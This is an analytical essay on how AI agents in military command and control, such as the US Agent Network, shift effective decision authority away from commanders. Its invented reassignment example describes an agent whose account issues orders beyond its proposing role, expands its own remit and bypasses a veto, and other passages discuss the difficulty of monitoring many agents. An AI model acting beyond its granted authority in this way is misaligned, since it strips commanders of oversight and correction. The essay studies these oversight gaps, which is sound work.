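# Command and control when AI systems change who holds decision authority

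## Command, control and decision authority: the basic ideas

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and equipment this requires. For most of military history, people did nearly all of the thinking. Staff officers collected reports, worked out what they meant and drew up plans, and a commander chose among the plans. Armed forces now give parts of this work to AI systems, which can also change who decides.

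On 25 June 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) unveiled Agent Network, a system that runs on AI agents, MeriTalk reported. An agent is a learned model (software whose behaviour comes from training on data) with tools, a memory and a control program added so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir's software already underpins the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control. Lumbra is a newer firm that builds software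 for coordinating agents.

The department also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken literally, this means that a person makes the final choice. Before that, though, someone or something has to select which information from the intelligence feeds deserves a commander's attention, and which few of dozens of possible responses appear on the screen. In Agent Network, the agents do much of that sorting. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, interpret the department's wider AI drive as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. Whether this is true of Agent Network depends on what "deciding" and "authority" mean.

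### Command, control and two kinds of authority

Command sets the purpose, limits and starting conditions of an operation. Control adjusts those conditions as the situation changes. For example, a commander exercises command by ordering a brigade to keep a river crossing open for two days, accepting that it may lose vehicles, and forbidding fire into the town on the far bank. The brigade's staff exercises control when it moves an air-defence battery, reroutes fuel and changes the patrol schedule during those two days. If the commander then gives up the crossing and orders a withdrawal, this is command again, because the purpose has changed. Alberts and Hayes (2006) make the same distinction in *Understanding Command and Control*. Once an operation is under way, they treat changes to roles, resources and rules as control, and a change of intent as command. They also insist that intent means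 little unless it includes a position on risk, which is why the order in the example had to address the possible loss of vehicles.

In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues report that academic critics find NATO's standard definitions circular and too focused on control. Two of those critics, McCann and Pigeau, proposed in 1999 that command is "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish a mission". Under that definition, a machine can never command, whatever work it does. Alberts and Hayes, by contrast, leave open who performs each function. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) prefer an open definition because it lets an analyst describe a change in who performs a function before anyone has settled whether doctrine permits the change. An open definition seems better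 for planning, because a headquarters that used only McCann and Pigeau's wording could not describe a case in which software had, in practice, begun to set the priorities.

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, as assigned by orders, law or doctrine. Effective authority is the power to determine what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. A general who signs every target list exactly as the staff prepares it has all of the formal authority over targets but little of the effective authority. This was true long before computers. Military doctrine tends to assume that the same person holds both. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian doctrine as giving the commander responsibility, authority and accountability, with the job of making decisions and leading. If the decision-making shifts to somebody or something else, the commander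 still has the responsibility, formal authority and accountability, and so can remain accountable for choices they did not effectively make.

### The decision cycle and its blind spots

Military writing about AI usually starts from speed, and the standard model of speed is the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a repeated sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A person first gathers information, then orients by working out what it means and what one could do about it, a step that their experience strongly influences. Each action changes the situation, so the sequence begins again with new observations. If one side completes the loop faster, it can act on a situation its opponent has not yet understood.

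NATO's own version, the C2 cycle, has three phases (collecting, decision-making and effecting) linked by a central function, connecting. Van Rijn and colleagues prefer it to Boyd's loop because its finer breakdown helps planners identify where a given technology fits. For instance, software that describes or analyses data mostly serves the collecting phase, while software that recommends actions serves decision-making. They add that the phases differ in importance and duration, although the usual diagram shows them as equal.

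Both models follow a single decision-maker through a sequence. Richard and colleagues point out that this leaves out the boundaries of authorisation, the interactions between levels of command, and the flow of information. When a column of vehicles approaches the river crossing, either cycle shows that the brigade must observe it, interpret it and choose a response. Neither shows that the brigade may fire on the near bank on its own authority but needs the division's permission to fire on the far bank, or that the division has drone footage the brigade lacks. If an agent replaces the staff officer who used to interpret the reports, the steps in the diagram stay the same and only the timing improves.

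A planner who thinks only in loops will therefore see something like Agent Network as just a way to speed up the loop. The American strategy encourages this view. In the Department of War (2026) memorandum that created the project, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered the department to measure cycle time.

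### Who may decide, who communicates, who knows

Alberts and Hayes describe any command arrangement by its position on three dimensions that the cycles leave out: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what), the pattern of interaction (who communicates with whom and how), and the distribution of information (who knows what). At one extreme, a single commander holds nearly all the decision rights, reports travel up and orders travel down, and only the headquarters sees the whole picture. At the other extreme, units decide for themselves, talk to their neighbours directly and share a common picture. Hepworth and colleagues observe that real forces nearly always mix the two.

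The dimensions can also change separately. Information used to travel along the lines of command, so people who knew more usually had the right to decide more. Alberts and Hayes noted twenty years ago that networks had loosened that link, and a battalion today may see everything its corps sees and still have no right to fire. Alberts and Vassiliou later used the same dimensions in their work on C2 failures, which supports the common view that the right information has to reach the right people in time. In *C2 by Design*, Conley, Freeman and colleagues apply them to operations that depend on people outside the commander's authority. They had partner organisations in mind, but a company that supplies and updates a commander's AI model also fits the description. Richard and colleagues argue that agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without anyone ordering it.

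Most Western armed forces say that they distribute decision rights by mission command. The commander states the purpose of the operation, the outcome wanted and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the method, an approach summarised in Australian doctrine as "what not how". When the situation departs from the plan, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within the commander's intent. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command, though practice still differs considerably between countries. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend it to machines. An autonomous system would work within a human commander's intent, much as a junior officer does, because constant human control would lose the speed for which armies buy such systems. But in their own review of the principles, they rate risk acceptance and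 competence as applicable to machines, commander's intent and disciplined initiative as applicable only in some contexts, and mutual trust as not applicable at all. Mutual trust is what makes delegation reasonable in mission command, so the analogy with a junior officer needs some other support, such as test results or hard limits on what the system can do.

### Loops within loops

A command runs many decision loops at once, each at its own speed. A decision loop is a repeated cycle of gathering information, deciding, acting and observing the result. Alberts and Hayes call their model of command fractal because every level of an organisation contains smaller copies of the whole, and command at one level sets the conditions under which lower levels work.

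Engagement loops are the fastest, taking seconds or minutes. *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?* (from JAPCC, NATO's air power centre) describes a fighter squadron that meets unexpected air defences and changes its tactics mid-sortie because it cannot wait for approval from above. Planning takes hours or days and follows the headquarters' battle rhythm, a fixed schedule of meetings and briefings at which the staff combines its assessments and the commander approves or redirects the work.

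Slower loops set limits for faster ones but cannot correct the faster ones in time. If a targeting cell makes one decision every ten minutes and the planning staff reviews its guidance every 24 hours, the cell makes 144 decisions between reviews. If a new tool halves the cell's decision time, that number rises to 288, all made under guidance that is up to a day old. A mistake in the guidance can then affect twice as many decisions before the staff reviews it. Speeding up one loop can therefore weaken the authority of the people who run the next slower one, even though their formal rights have not changed.

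Learned models add a loop that earlier equipment hardly had. Hegseth's memorandum directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. So the software that ranks a commander's options can change within weeks, on a timetable that depends on companies' releases. Some of the people who decide in this loop work for those companies. Others are officials, who can be hard to identify. The office that leads Agent Network became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's new website listed only its two most senior officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople did not say who was running the Maven Smart System.

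### Four stages of work, and the person's place in them

Deciding involves several kinds of work, and a machine might take over only some of them. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that automation can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A system can automate one stage fully and leave another entirely to people, so designers can choose separately how far to automate each stage.

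Agent Network, as the department describes it, acquires and analyses information and then enters the third stage, because drawing up options is part of choosing. The official assurance covers the end of the third stage, where someone picks a target, and the fourth, where someone strikes it. The project's original remit was wider than the assurance might suggest. Hegseth's memorandum covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The two statements are compatible, since software can support a strike without ordering it. But the boundary between supporting a decision and making it falls within the third stage, and a boundary within a stage is hard to police.

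Three common phrases describe a person's role in a system's decisions. A person is *in* the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on* the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is *out of* the loop if the system completes the cycle with nobody in a position to approve or stop it. Scholars still disagree about the exact boundaries. The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, classes a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so a weapon with a person on the loop counts as autonomous. Agent Network, as officially described, falls outside that definition.

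The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are misleading when applied to whole systems. For the decision to strike, the department's account puts the commander in the loop. For the continuous scanning, having a person approve every query would defeat the purpose, so operators there are on the loop at best. A person's position also depends on which loop is meant. A ship's captain might set an air-defence system to fire automatically for the next hour at anything that approaches above a certain speed from a certain direction. The captain is on or out of the engagement loop for that hour, but was fully in the slower loop that set the conditions. Whether this amounts to adequate human authority depends largely on how well the captain could foresee what the system would do.

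### Rules, learned models and agents

That foresight was often possible with older automation. For example, an alarm might sound whenever an aircraft without a transponder signal comes within 50 kilometres. Someone wrote that rule, and anyone can read it and work out where it will fail, such as when a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder. They can also expect it to fail in the same way next year.

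A learned model has no explicit rule that evaluators can read to see how it will behave. Its developers cannot yet interpret its internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour, so evaluators mostly test it on selected inputs and observe the outputs. They can never test every input, and Richard and colleagues note that both abilities and failures can therefore be discovered after a system has entered service.

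Agents make prediction harder still. An agent chooses which sources to consult, keeps a memory from one watch to the next, and may hand parts of a task to other agents in ordinary language. Each step also becomes the input of the next. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 98 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 per cent. Real errors are not independent, because an agent that misreads a report at the third step will reason from the misreading at the fourth, so testing single steps repeatedly reveals little about how the whole chain will perform. Memory is a further problem, as Richard and colleagues stress, because an agent that has accumulated a week of context is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change to it.

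Control is also harder when there are many agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme described many Pentagon teams deploying agents and enthusiasm for letting people build their own. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

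## Mapping who decides what before and after an AI system arrives

To know what an AI agent has changed, a headquarters needs a record of who decided what before the agent arrived. An organisation chart doesn't show this, because it lists posts, and each post covers many kinds of work. In a single hour, an operations officer may interpret an order, notice that a unit is short of fuel, rank three possible replacements and recommend one to the commander. If software took over the ranking, the chart would not change.

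Planners therefore start from functions, and describe each one by its inputs and output without naming who performs it. For example, they would write "Rank the units that could take over this task" rather than "The operations officer's recommendation", because the second phrase already specifies who does the work.

### Two inventories of command functions

The US Air Force's inventory is the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, it divides all of C2 into 52 subfunctions, each describing one kind of choice and the information it requires. The four areas are battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management (roughly, directing forces during the fight). Battle management has 13 subfunctions. "Perceive actionable entity" feeds into "match effectors",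 which finds the units or weapons that could do the job and feeds into "generate battle courses of action".

According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management*, the Air Force wanted the model because people who observed C2 at its major commands could describe the process but could not tell whether it was good. Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia complained in the article that the Air Force parked the 13 functions "all over the place" without knowing how they interacted. Under the model, units may still place the functions wherever suits the mission, but they can see which functions they are placing. At the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024), Brigadier General Daniel Clayton argued that even if the first 12 hours of a war in the Pacific required tens of thousands of planning and battle-management decisions, every one would fit into one of 25 subfunctions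 (13 for battle management and 12 for planning). His claim is still mostly a hypothesis. The Air Force's 2025 experiments covered three of the 13 battle-management functions, and good results with software for those three are weak evidence that the whole list is complete.

In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the "perceive actionable entity" function determines which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against an entity, from targeting to rescue to resupply. DefenseScoop describes it more briefly as determining whether an object of interest should become a target. A developer who worked from the shorter description would build a tool that never proposes a rescue. Even the official definition combines three different questions. Whether an action is possible is a matter of fact, whether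 it is permissible is a matter of law and orders, and whether it is desirable depends on the commander's purpose. A headquarters might reasonably give those questions to three different people, or give only the first to a machine.

"Match effectors" raises a similar problem. A solicitation to industry, posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, defines its main output as a *partially* ordered set of matches between effects and the units that could achieve them. In a partial order, some pairs are unranked. If one aircraft can arrive sooner and another would use fewer scarce missiles, neither ranks higher until someone decides how many missiles a saved minute is worth. An operator's screen will probably show a single ranked list. Whoever turns the partial order into that list makes this trade-off, so the inventory needs a line for that decision.

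The British inventory comes from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which presented it at a symposium in November 2023. Niven, in *The Anatomy of Command and Control*, started from a workshop that asked why C2 exists, and then listed the activities that this purpose requires. There are six high-level functions:

- orientate: learn one's role in the operation
- understand: bring together the purpose, the situation and the means available
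- design: choose a response
- implement: put the response into practice through others
- regulate: assess and correct
- align: stay coherent with other parts of the force

The 38 narrower functions beneath them apply to both a large headquarters and a single tank commander. Niven avoided standard military terms because a familiar term tends to carry an assumption about who does the work.

For a planner, the most useful part of the Dstl model is how it divides choosing a response into three functions. "Explore Design" finds plausible responses. "Identify Solution Criteria" brings in risk appetite, ethics and past experience. "Decide Design" is the formal decision. An agent that offers a commander three ranked courses of action performs "Explore Design" and, by ranking them, some of "Identify Solution Criteria". An assurance that "the commander decides" covers only "Decide Design". Dstl also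 counts functions as part of one command node even when different organisations perform them, so a company that analyses information under contract appears on the map along with the headquarters it serves.

Some reviewers told Niven that such loosely described functions lacked rigour. Niven replied that arguing over exact definitions gets in the way of thinking about alternatives. The reviewers seem right about buying software, because a developer needs the Air Force's exact inputs and outputs. Looser descriptions are better for finding work that nobody had thought to list. Niven also compared the model with an earlier one, the "Essence of C2", which was based on a study of what existing headquarters do. The earlier model had no equivalent of "agency" (the means and authority available for acting) and could represent only the relationship of superior to subordinate. Anyone who builds an inventory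 only by watching a headquarters at work likewise risks building the present division of labour into it.

### The authority table

Once the functions are on paper, the planner enters who holds each part of each decision.

| Role | What the holder does |
|---|---|
| Frames the question | Sets what needs deciding, within what limits, and what counts as a good answer |
| Proposes | Produces the options |
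| Decides | Chooses one, or chooses to do nothing |
| Carries out | Turns the choice into orders or actions |
| Can veto | Stops a choice that someone else has made |
| Monitors | Checks what happened and whether it worked |
| May change the allocation | Alters who holds any of these roles |

Four of the roles come from the economics of the firm. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argued that organisations survive the separation of ownership from control by ensuring that the people who initiate and implement a decision are not the only ones who ratify and monitor it. Otherwise, managers who don't bear the losses may act against the interests of those who do. A learned model bears no losses, but it also has no salary or career to protect, so the analogy is imperfect. Their rule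 is still a quick way to check a completed table, because if one actor both proposes and monitors, nobody else is well placed to notice its mistakes.

The last role is easy to forget. Reassigning an activity or changing an authorisation rule is itself an action that somebody needs the authority to take, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out about research teams.

Each role needs two entries, one for formal authority and one for effective authority. Orders, law and doctrine supply the formal entry. A planner can fill in the effective entry by sampling recent decisions and asking who would have changed the outcome by acting differently. The planner has to do this both before and after the AI system arrives. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives an invented example of a company that maps only formal authority. It sets up an agent to approve discounts, using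 the roles in its documented policy. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks the right to approve them, but it cannot recognise that staff actually rely on someone else who has no formal authority in the system.

The table also avoids some arguments over words. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible for the model, uses "human on the loop" for an arrangement in which the computer makes, prioritizes and sequences all the recommendations and the person makes some final decisions. The usual term for that arrangement is "human *in* the loop". Planners who disagree about the term would still fill in the table the same way, with "machine" beside "proposes" and "person" beside "decides".

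### How effective authority moves without an order

**Choosing the sources.** In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains the shared picture of the sea around a naval task group and queries the ships, aircraft and sensors it judges best able to fill the gaps. The agent therefore decides what counts as a gap, and may be the only thing looking for one. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras to track a role-player. The role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's feed below others, though nothing had malfunctioned. An analyst found the match by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that the person had left. Talbert offers the story as an illustration, not as proof, which seems right.

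**Filtering the options.** Talbert is mainly concerned about options that never reach the commander. This differs from automation bias, in which a person sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews had human observations that contradicted the automated classifications but trusted the classifications, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. If software has already removed the alternatives, training people to be sceptical won't bring them back. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same point about companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

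Staffs have always filtered options, and Talbert accepts that the problem is old. A commander who sees three courses of action doesn't see the thirty that the planners threw out. But the commander can ask a planner what else the staff considered, and usually somebody else in the room remembers. The volume is also new. In the Air Force's second 2025 experiment, SIGNAL Media reports, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No crew will read 300 options in a fight, so a ranking or a cut-off must determine which few they read.

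**Reordering priorities.** In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent coordinates several levels of command and adjusts priorities as the campaign develops. Reordering priorities is control, so the agent has acquired a decision right by default. The commander may also be unable to tell why the priorities changed, because new intelligence and a misreading of the commander's intent can produce the same revised list. Each revision sends new tasks to the levels below before anyone has worked out the cause.

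**An agent's tools may permit more than its orders do.** For example, an order may limit the agent to making recommendations while its software account lets it send messages, change records or issue taskings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends assessing what a system can cause as well as what it is authorized to do, since written restrictions work only if procedures and technical controls enforce them. When filling in this line of the table, a planner should read the account permissions before the order.

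**Routine approval.** Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when a superior's right to overrule stops mattering. In their model, a superior learns enough about the options to choose independently with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. An informed superior picks what they prefer. An uninformed one accepts the proposal, because picking blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

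(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose an officer can properly study 80 per cent of cases and the staff has a proposal ready in 90 per cent. The staff's proposal then determines the outcome in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of cases. If a new tool produces many more proposals and the officer can study only 10 per cent of cases, the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, even though the officer's formal rights have not changed.

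How much the superior loses by rubber-stamping depends on the model's congruence parameter *α*. When the subordinate's preferred option goes through, the superior receives on average a share *α* of what their own best choice would have yielded. If *α* is close to 1, the superior loses little by rubber-stamping and saves time. A commander has some idea of *α* for a long-serving human deputy, but can estimate it for a learned model only by testing, and the estimate may no longer hold after the next update.

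*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that as systems become more autonomous, human authority has more influence in design, programming and authorisation than at the moment of action, and is spread across designers, commanders and operators. The Transformational Model was built partly to support this shift. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed it, explains in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war* (Brown) that it lets developers find areas where machines can take on decision-making roles and leave people the decisions that need moral judgement. Zall told DefenseScoop that services running "behind the glass", mostly unseen by the battle manager, would offer options that counterbalance human biases. Somebody then has to decide which human tendencies count as biases. A commander's reluctance to risk a tanker aircraft might be a bias or a considered position on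 risk, and a developer who corrects for it has taken over part of "Identify Solution Criteria".

Existing policy requires little of this to be visible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that rank targets or courses of action, on the presumption that such systems preserve human judgement. They think the presumption is flawed because the software structures the decision before a person considers it.

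### A worked example: an agent that proposes reassigning units

In an invented example, a division headquarters commands several brigades and a few dozen supporting units. One of its functions is to reassign units between tasks, which is close to what the Dstl model calls "Resource Balancing". Twice a day, the operations staff compare the available units with the priority tasks in the commander's guidance and draft changes. Under standing orders, the duty officer may approve moves between support areas, but only the commander may approve changes to the units that protect the main effort, the attack on which the operation chiefly depends. The chief of staff may stop any draft before it goes out. The senior logistics officer also sees the drafts and has no right to block them, but can usually stop one by objecting.

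The headquarters then adds an agent like the one in Richard and colleagues' force-allocation scenario. The agent tracks the status of every unit by querying reporting systems, logistics feeds and communications networks, and it proposes reassignments when it finds opportunities, without waiting for a request. Under the brief order that introduces it, the agent proposes and people decide. All proposals appear in one queue on the duty officer's screen, and the duty officer is supposed to forward the reserved ones to the commander. The technicians let the agent's account issue tasking orders directly so that approved changes go out at once.

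One morning the queue contains two proposals, both taken from Richard and colleagues. One would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other would reassign the unit screening the main effort (watching its front and flanks for the enemy) an hour before the main effort moves, leaving the main effort unscreened when it is most vulnerable. The table below is for the second proposal.

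| Role | Before: formal | Before: effective | After: formal | After: effective | Where formal and effective part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames the question | Commander | Commander | Commander | Agent, which picks the opportunities to raise and when | **After** |
| Proposes | Operations staff | Operations staff | Agent | Agent | Nowhere |
| Decides | Commander | Commander | Commander | Duty officer, or the agent if the duty officer approves unread | **After** |
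| Carries out | Operations staff | Operations staff | Operations staff | Agent, with or without approval | **After** |
| Can veto | Chief of staff | Chief of staff and senior logistics officer | Chief of staff | Nobody, unless the duty officer raises the alarm | **Before and after** |
| Monitors | Watch officers | Watch officers | Watch officers | Agent and watch officers, who rely on the picture it assembles | **After** |
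| May change the allocation | Commander | Commander | Commander | Commander, the technicians and the supplier | **After** |

Formal and effective authority differed in one of the seven rows before the agent arrived and in six afterwards. The order explicitly reassigned only one role, proposing. The role of carrying out decisions passed to the agent because the technicians let its account issue tasking orders. Most of the other changes resulted from the queue, those same permissions and the pace.

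A planner would most easily miss the veto row. The logistics officer's check disappeared when drafts stopped going to that officer, though nobody decided to remove it. It was never in the standing orders, so the people who installed the agent had no reason to preserve it. The chief of staff still has a formal veto, but approved orders now go out before the chief of staff sees them.

The bottom row is also less fixed than it looks. When new units come under the division's command, the agent in Richard and colleagues' scenario adds them to its picture and starts making proposals about them. Its remit grows without the commander deciding whether it should.

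For the maintenance unit, the table differs mainly in the "decides" row, where the duty officer holds formal authority both before and after. Several of the other gaps remain, but they matter much less. A headquarters might accept that the duty officer approves most such moves without reading them, because a bad one wastes a few hours and someone can reverse it. But both proposals are formally unit reassignments. Richard and colleagues use the pair to show how ordinary test methods fail, since a tester who groups inputs by type would put both in one class and examine only one of them. The inventory has the same weakness if it lists "reassign a unit" on a single line.

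The planner should therefore split the line in two, with separate tables for units that protect the main effort and units that do not. But which group a unit belongs to depends on the current plan. A maintenance unit that is keeping the only bridge open belongs with the screening force until the last vehicle has crossed. Sorting proposals into the two groups is therefore a separate function, and it needs its own line in the inventory, with a named person beside "decides".

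## Predicting how a shift in authority affects the whole command

An authority table shows where decisions have moved. Whether the command then works better or worse also depends on how other functions are affected, because each function's output is an input to others. If the division's agent moves a maintenance unit, the brigade that was counting on it has to find other mechanics, the transport office has to find trucks, and the planners writing tomorrow's order have to plan for fewer tanks. The full disruption may not appear until the next day, even though the move took only minutes to arrange.

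A planner can trace such effects by taking each row in which effective authority changed, listing the functions that use its output, and checking how each will perform. Richard and colleagues judge C2 by eight criteria, drawing on NATO's code of practice for C2 assessment. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the division's agent.

| Criterion | Meaning | What to check for the reassignment agent |
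|---|---|---|
| Information quality | The picture is accurate, complete and relevant | Which units' reports did the agent not query? |
| Situational awareness | The commander's understanding is accurate and current | Does the commander know which units moved in the last hour? |
| Understanding | People interpret the operational implications correctly | Does the duty officer realise that a move exposes the main effort? |
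| Shared awareness | Shifts, levels of command and partners have a consistent picture | Do the brigades learn of a move when the division does? |
| Decision quality | Decisions are appropriate and correct | Would an experienced logistics officer have made the move? |
| Decision timeliness | Decisions come within the time required | Does approval come before the unit is needed? |
| Synchronisation | Actions and resources fit together | Do the unit, its fuel and its trucks arrive together? |
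| Calibrated trust and oversight | Operators rely on the system as far as its performance warrants, and can override it | Does the duty officer reject the bad proposals? |

One change can improve some criteria and harm others. In the scenario where an agent maintains the picture of the sea around a task group, an officer coming on watch inherits an up-to-date picture, so shared awareness improves. But the agent passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from real observations. The officer can't tell how far to trust a contact on the screen, so calibrated trust gets worse. An evaluator who measured only how quickly each new watch understood the situation would call the agent a success. Richard and colleagues inferred these effects from how agents work and did not test them in a headquarters, so a planner should treat them as possibilities to check for.

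### Speeding up one step

In an invented example, a headquarters takes 60 minutes to turn a new report into an order. The staff spends 14 minutes collecting information, 10 interpreting it and 19 planning. The commander takes 8 minutes to approve a plan, and the staff takes 9 to write and send the order. A new tool then cuts the planning step by 90 per cent, to 1.9 minutes. The cycle becomes

60 − (0.9 × 19) = 42.9 minutes.

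Planning is now ten times faster, but the whole cycle is only 1.4 times faster. Even if planning were instant, the cycle would still take 41 minutes.

The queue for approval is a bigger problem. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a vision paper from US Army researchers, calls for planning software that runs continuously and adjusts its courses of action as information arrives. The tool in the example takes 1.9 minutes per plan, so it would produce about 32 an hour. The commander needs 8 minutes to consider each plan and could get through seven or eight an hour. When people did the planning, the commander received about three an hour and kept up easily. With the tool running continuously, the backlog would grow by about 24 plans an hour, and after four hours nearly 100 would be waiting, most of them out of date. Thirty-two plans an hour is a modest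 figure, since software in the Air Force's experiments generated thousands of solutions in an hour.

Most ways of clearing the queue move authority. The commander could spend less than two minutes on each plan, but a person can review only so much in that time. Deputies could approve some of the plans, or software could rank them and discard the rest. The least disruptive remedy is probably to have the tool plan only when the commander is ready for a plan. This would keep the cycle at about 43 minutes, because the queue came from running the tool continuously. The headquarters would react more slowly to news that arrives mid-cycle, but it could choose a few events in advance that would trigger a new plan.

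Faster orders can also overwhelm the units that receive them. A company that needs 50 minutes to pack up and move finishes before the next order under a 60-minute cycle. Under a 43-minute cycle, the next order arrives while the company is still on the road, and the company turns round if its destination has changed. Headquarters staff who measure only their own cycle time will see that timeliness has improved but won't notice that synchronisation has got worse.

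Tempo can change how a whole force fights, because software speeds up some kinds of work more than others. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, the defence scholar Peter Layton discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected members of Hamas. Foot soldiers were easier to find quickly than senior commanders, so they came to dominate the target lists, although the commanders mattered more strategically. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. Layton thinks this may have pushed the army towards attrition, the gradual destruction of the enemy's people and equipment, because attrition is easier to count than an opponent's will to fight. He also suggests that decision-support software contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, but calls that link unprovable. Other factors, including the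 war's political aims, could also explain the Israeli case. A headquarters can easily check for the same effect by comparing the mix of targets before and after a tool arrives.

### Centralisation and mission command

Many officers worry that AI will let senior commanders run small units themselves. Prussian generals developed mission command largely because nineteenth-century armies moved too fast and too far for anyone to direct them from the centre. That reason is weaker if a general can now see every company on a screen. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that an apparently complete picture may tempt senior leaders to micromanage. Its best evidence is the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". The observation comes from the army's own experience, but it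 concerns digital tools in general and includes no measurements.

The same article describes a 1990s prediction that mission command would die with the last non-digital company command. Western armies have since adopted digital systems throughout and still teach mission command. Their practice may have changed more than their doctrine, but the prediction was at least too simple.

Others expect AI to let junior leaders do more. McDowell and colleagues think it would give them a much wider view of the battle, so they could coordinate complex actions with less communication. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote, a retired US Air Force general, suggests that a commander train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations before a war and give copies to subordinates. If jamming then cut the link to headquarters, each copy would continue to apply the commander's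 priorities in more detail than a written order could.

The evidence for this side is also thin. McDowell and colleagues illustrate their vision with fictional soldiers, and Hinote offers hypotheses about who should decide what. The closest example to a fielded system is Svod, a Russian system that combines data from drones, sensors and battlefield reports. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, Russia introduced it partly because its officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements, and it aims to speed up decisions at lower levels. Russia's army has traditionally had rigid, centralised command, so the example counts against the idea that only armies with a culture of delegation will use AI to delegate. However, it shows only what Russia wants from the system, not whether junior officers now make more decisions.

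The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Decisions move down to a battalion commander who follows Hinote's algorithm, but much of their content now comes from higher up, because the algorithm's priorities come from the senior commander's simulations. Hinote expects subordinates to notice when an algorithm departs from the commander's intent, for instance by using up scarce missiles because it miscalculates their chance of success, and to correct it while it keeps running. But Hinote also thinks going back to human-only command would be unacceptably slow. A subordinate may therefore adjust the model but can't really set it aside, which is less freedom than mission command normally gives.

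Since neither side has experimental evidence, a planner has to look at the particular command. The most useful facts seem to be who can see a unit's data, who can send it orders directly, and whether its tools work without a link to headquarters. If a division can watch and message every platoon, and the battalion's planning tool stops whenever the link to the division's server fails, the division will probably gain authority. A tool that runs on the battalion's own vehicles and keeps working under jamming tends to shift authority toward the battalion instead.

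### Coordination without the staff

An agent that plans a campaign may assign supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents and merge their plans. Richard and colleagues point out that each plan can be sound on its own but rely on different positions and timings from the others. For example, the supply plan may schedule fuel to reach the forward battalion at 0600, while the strike plan has the battalion refuelled and across the river by 0500. The reconnaissance plan may send the only available drone north at 0430, when the strike plan calls for it to confirm a target. Testers who examined each plan separately would pass all three.

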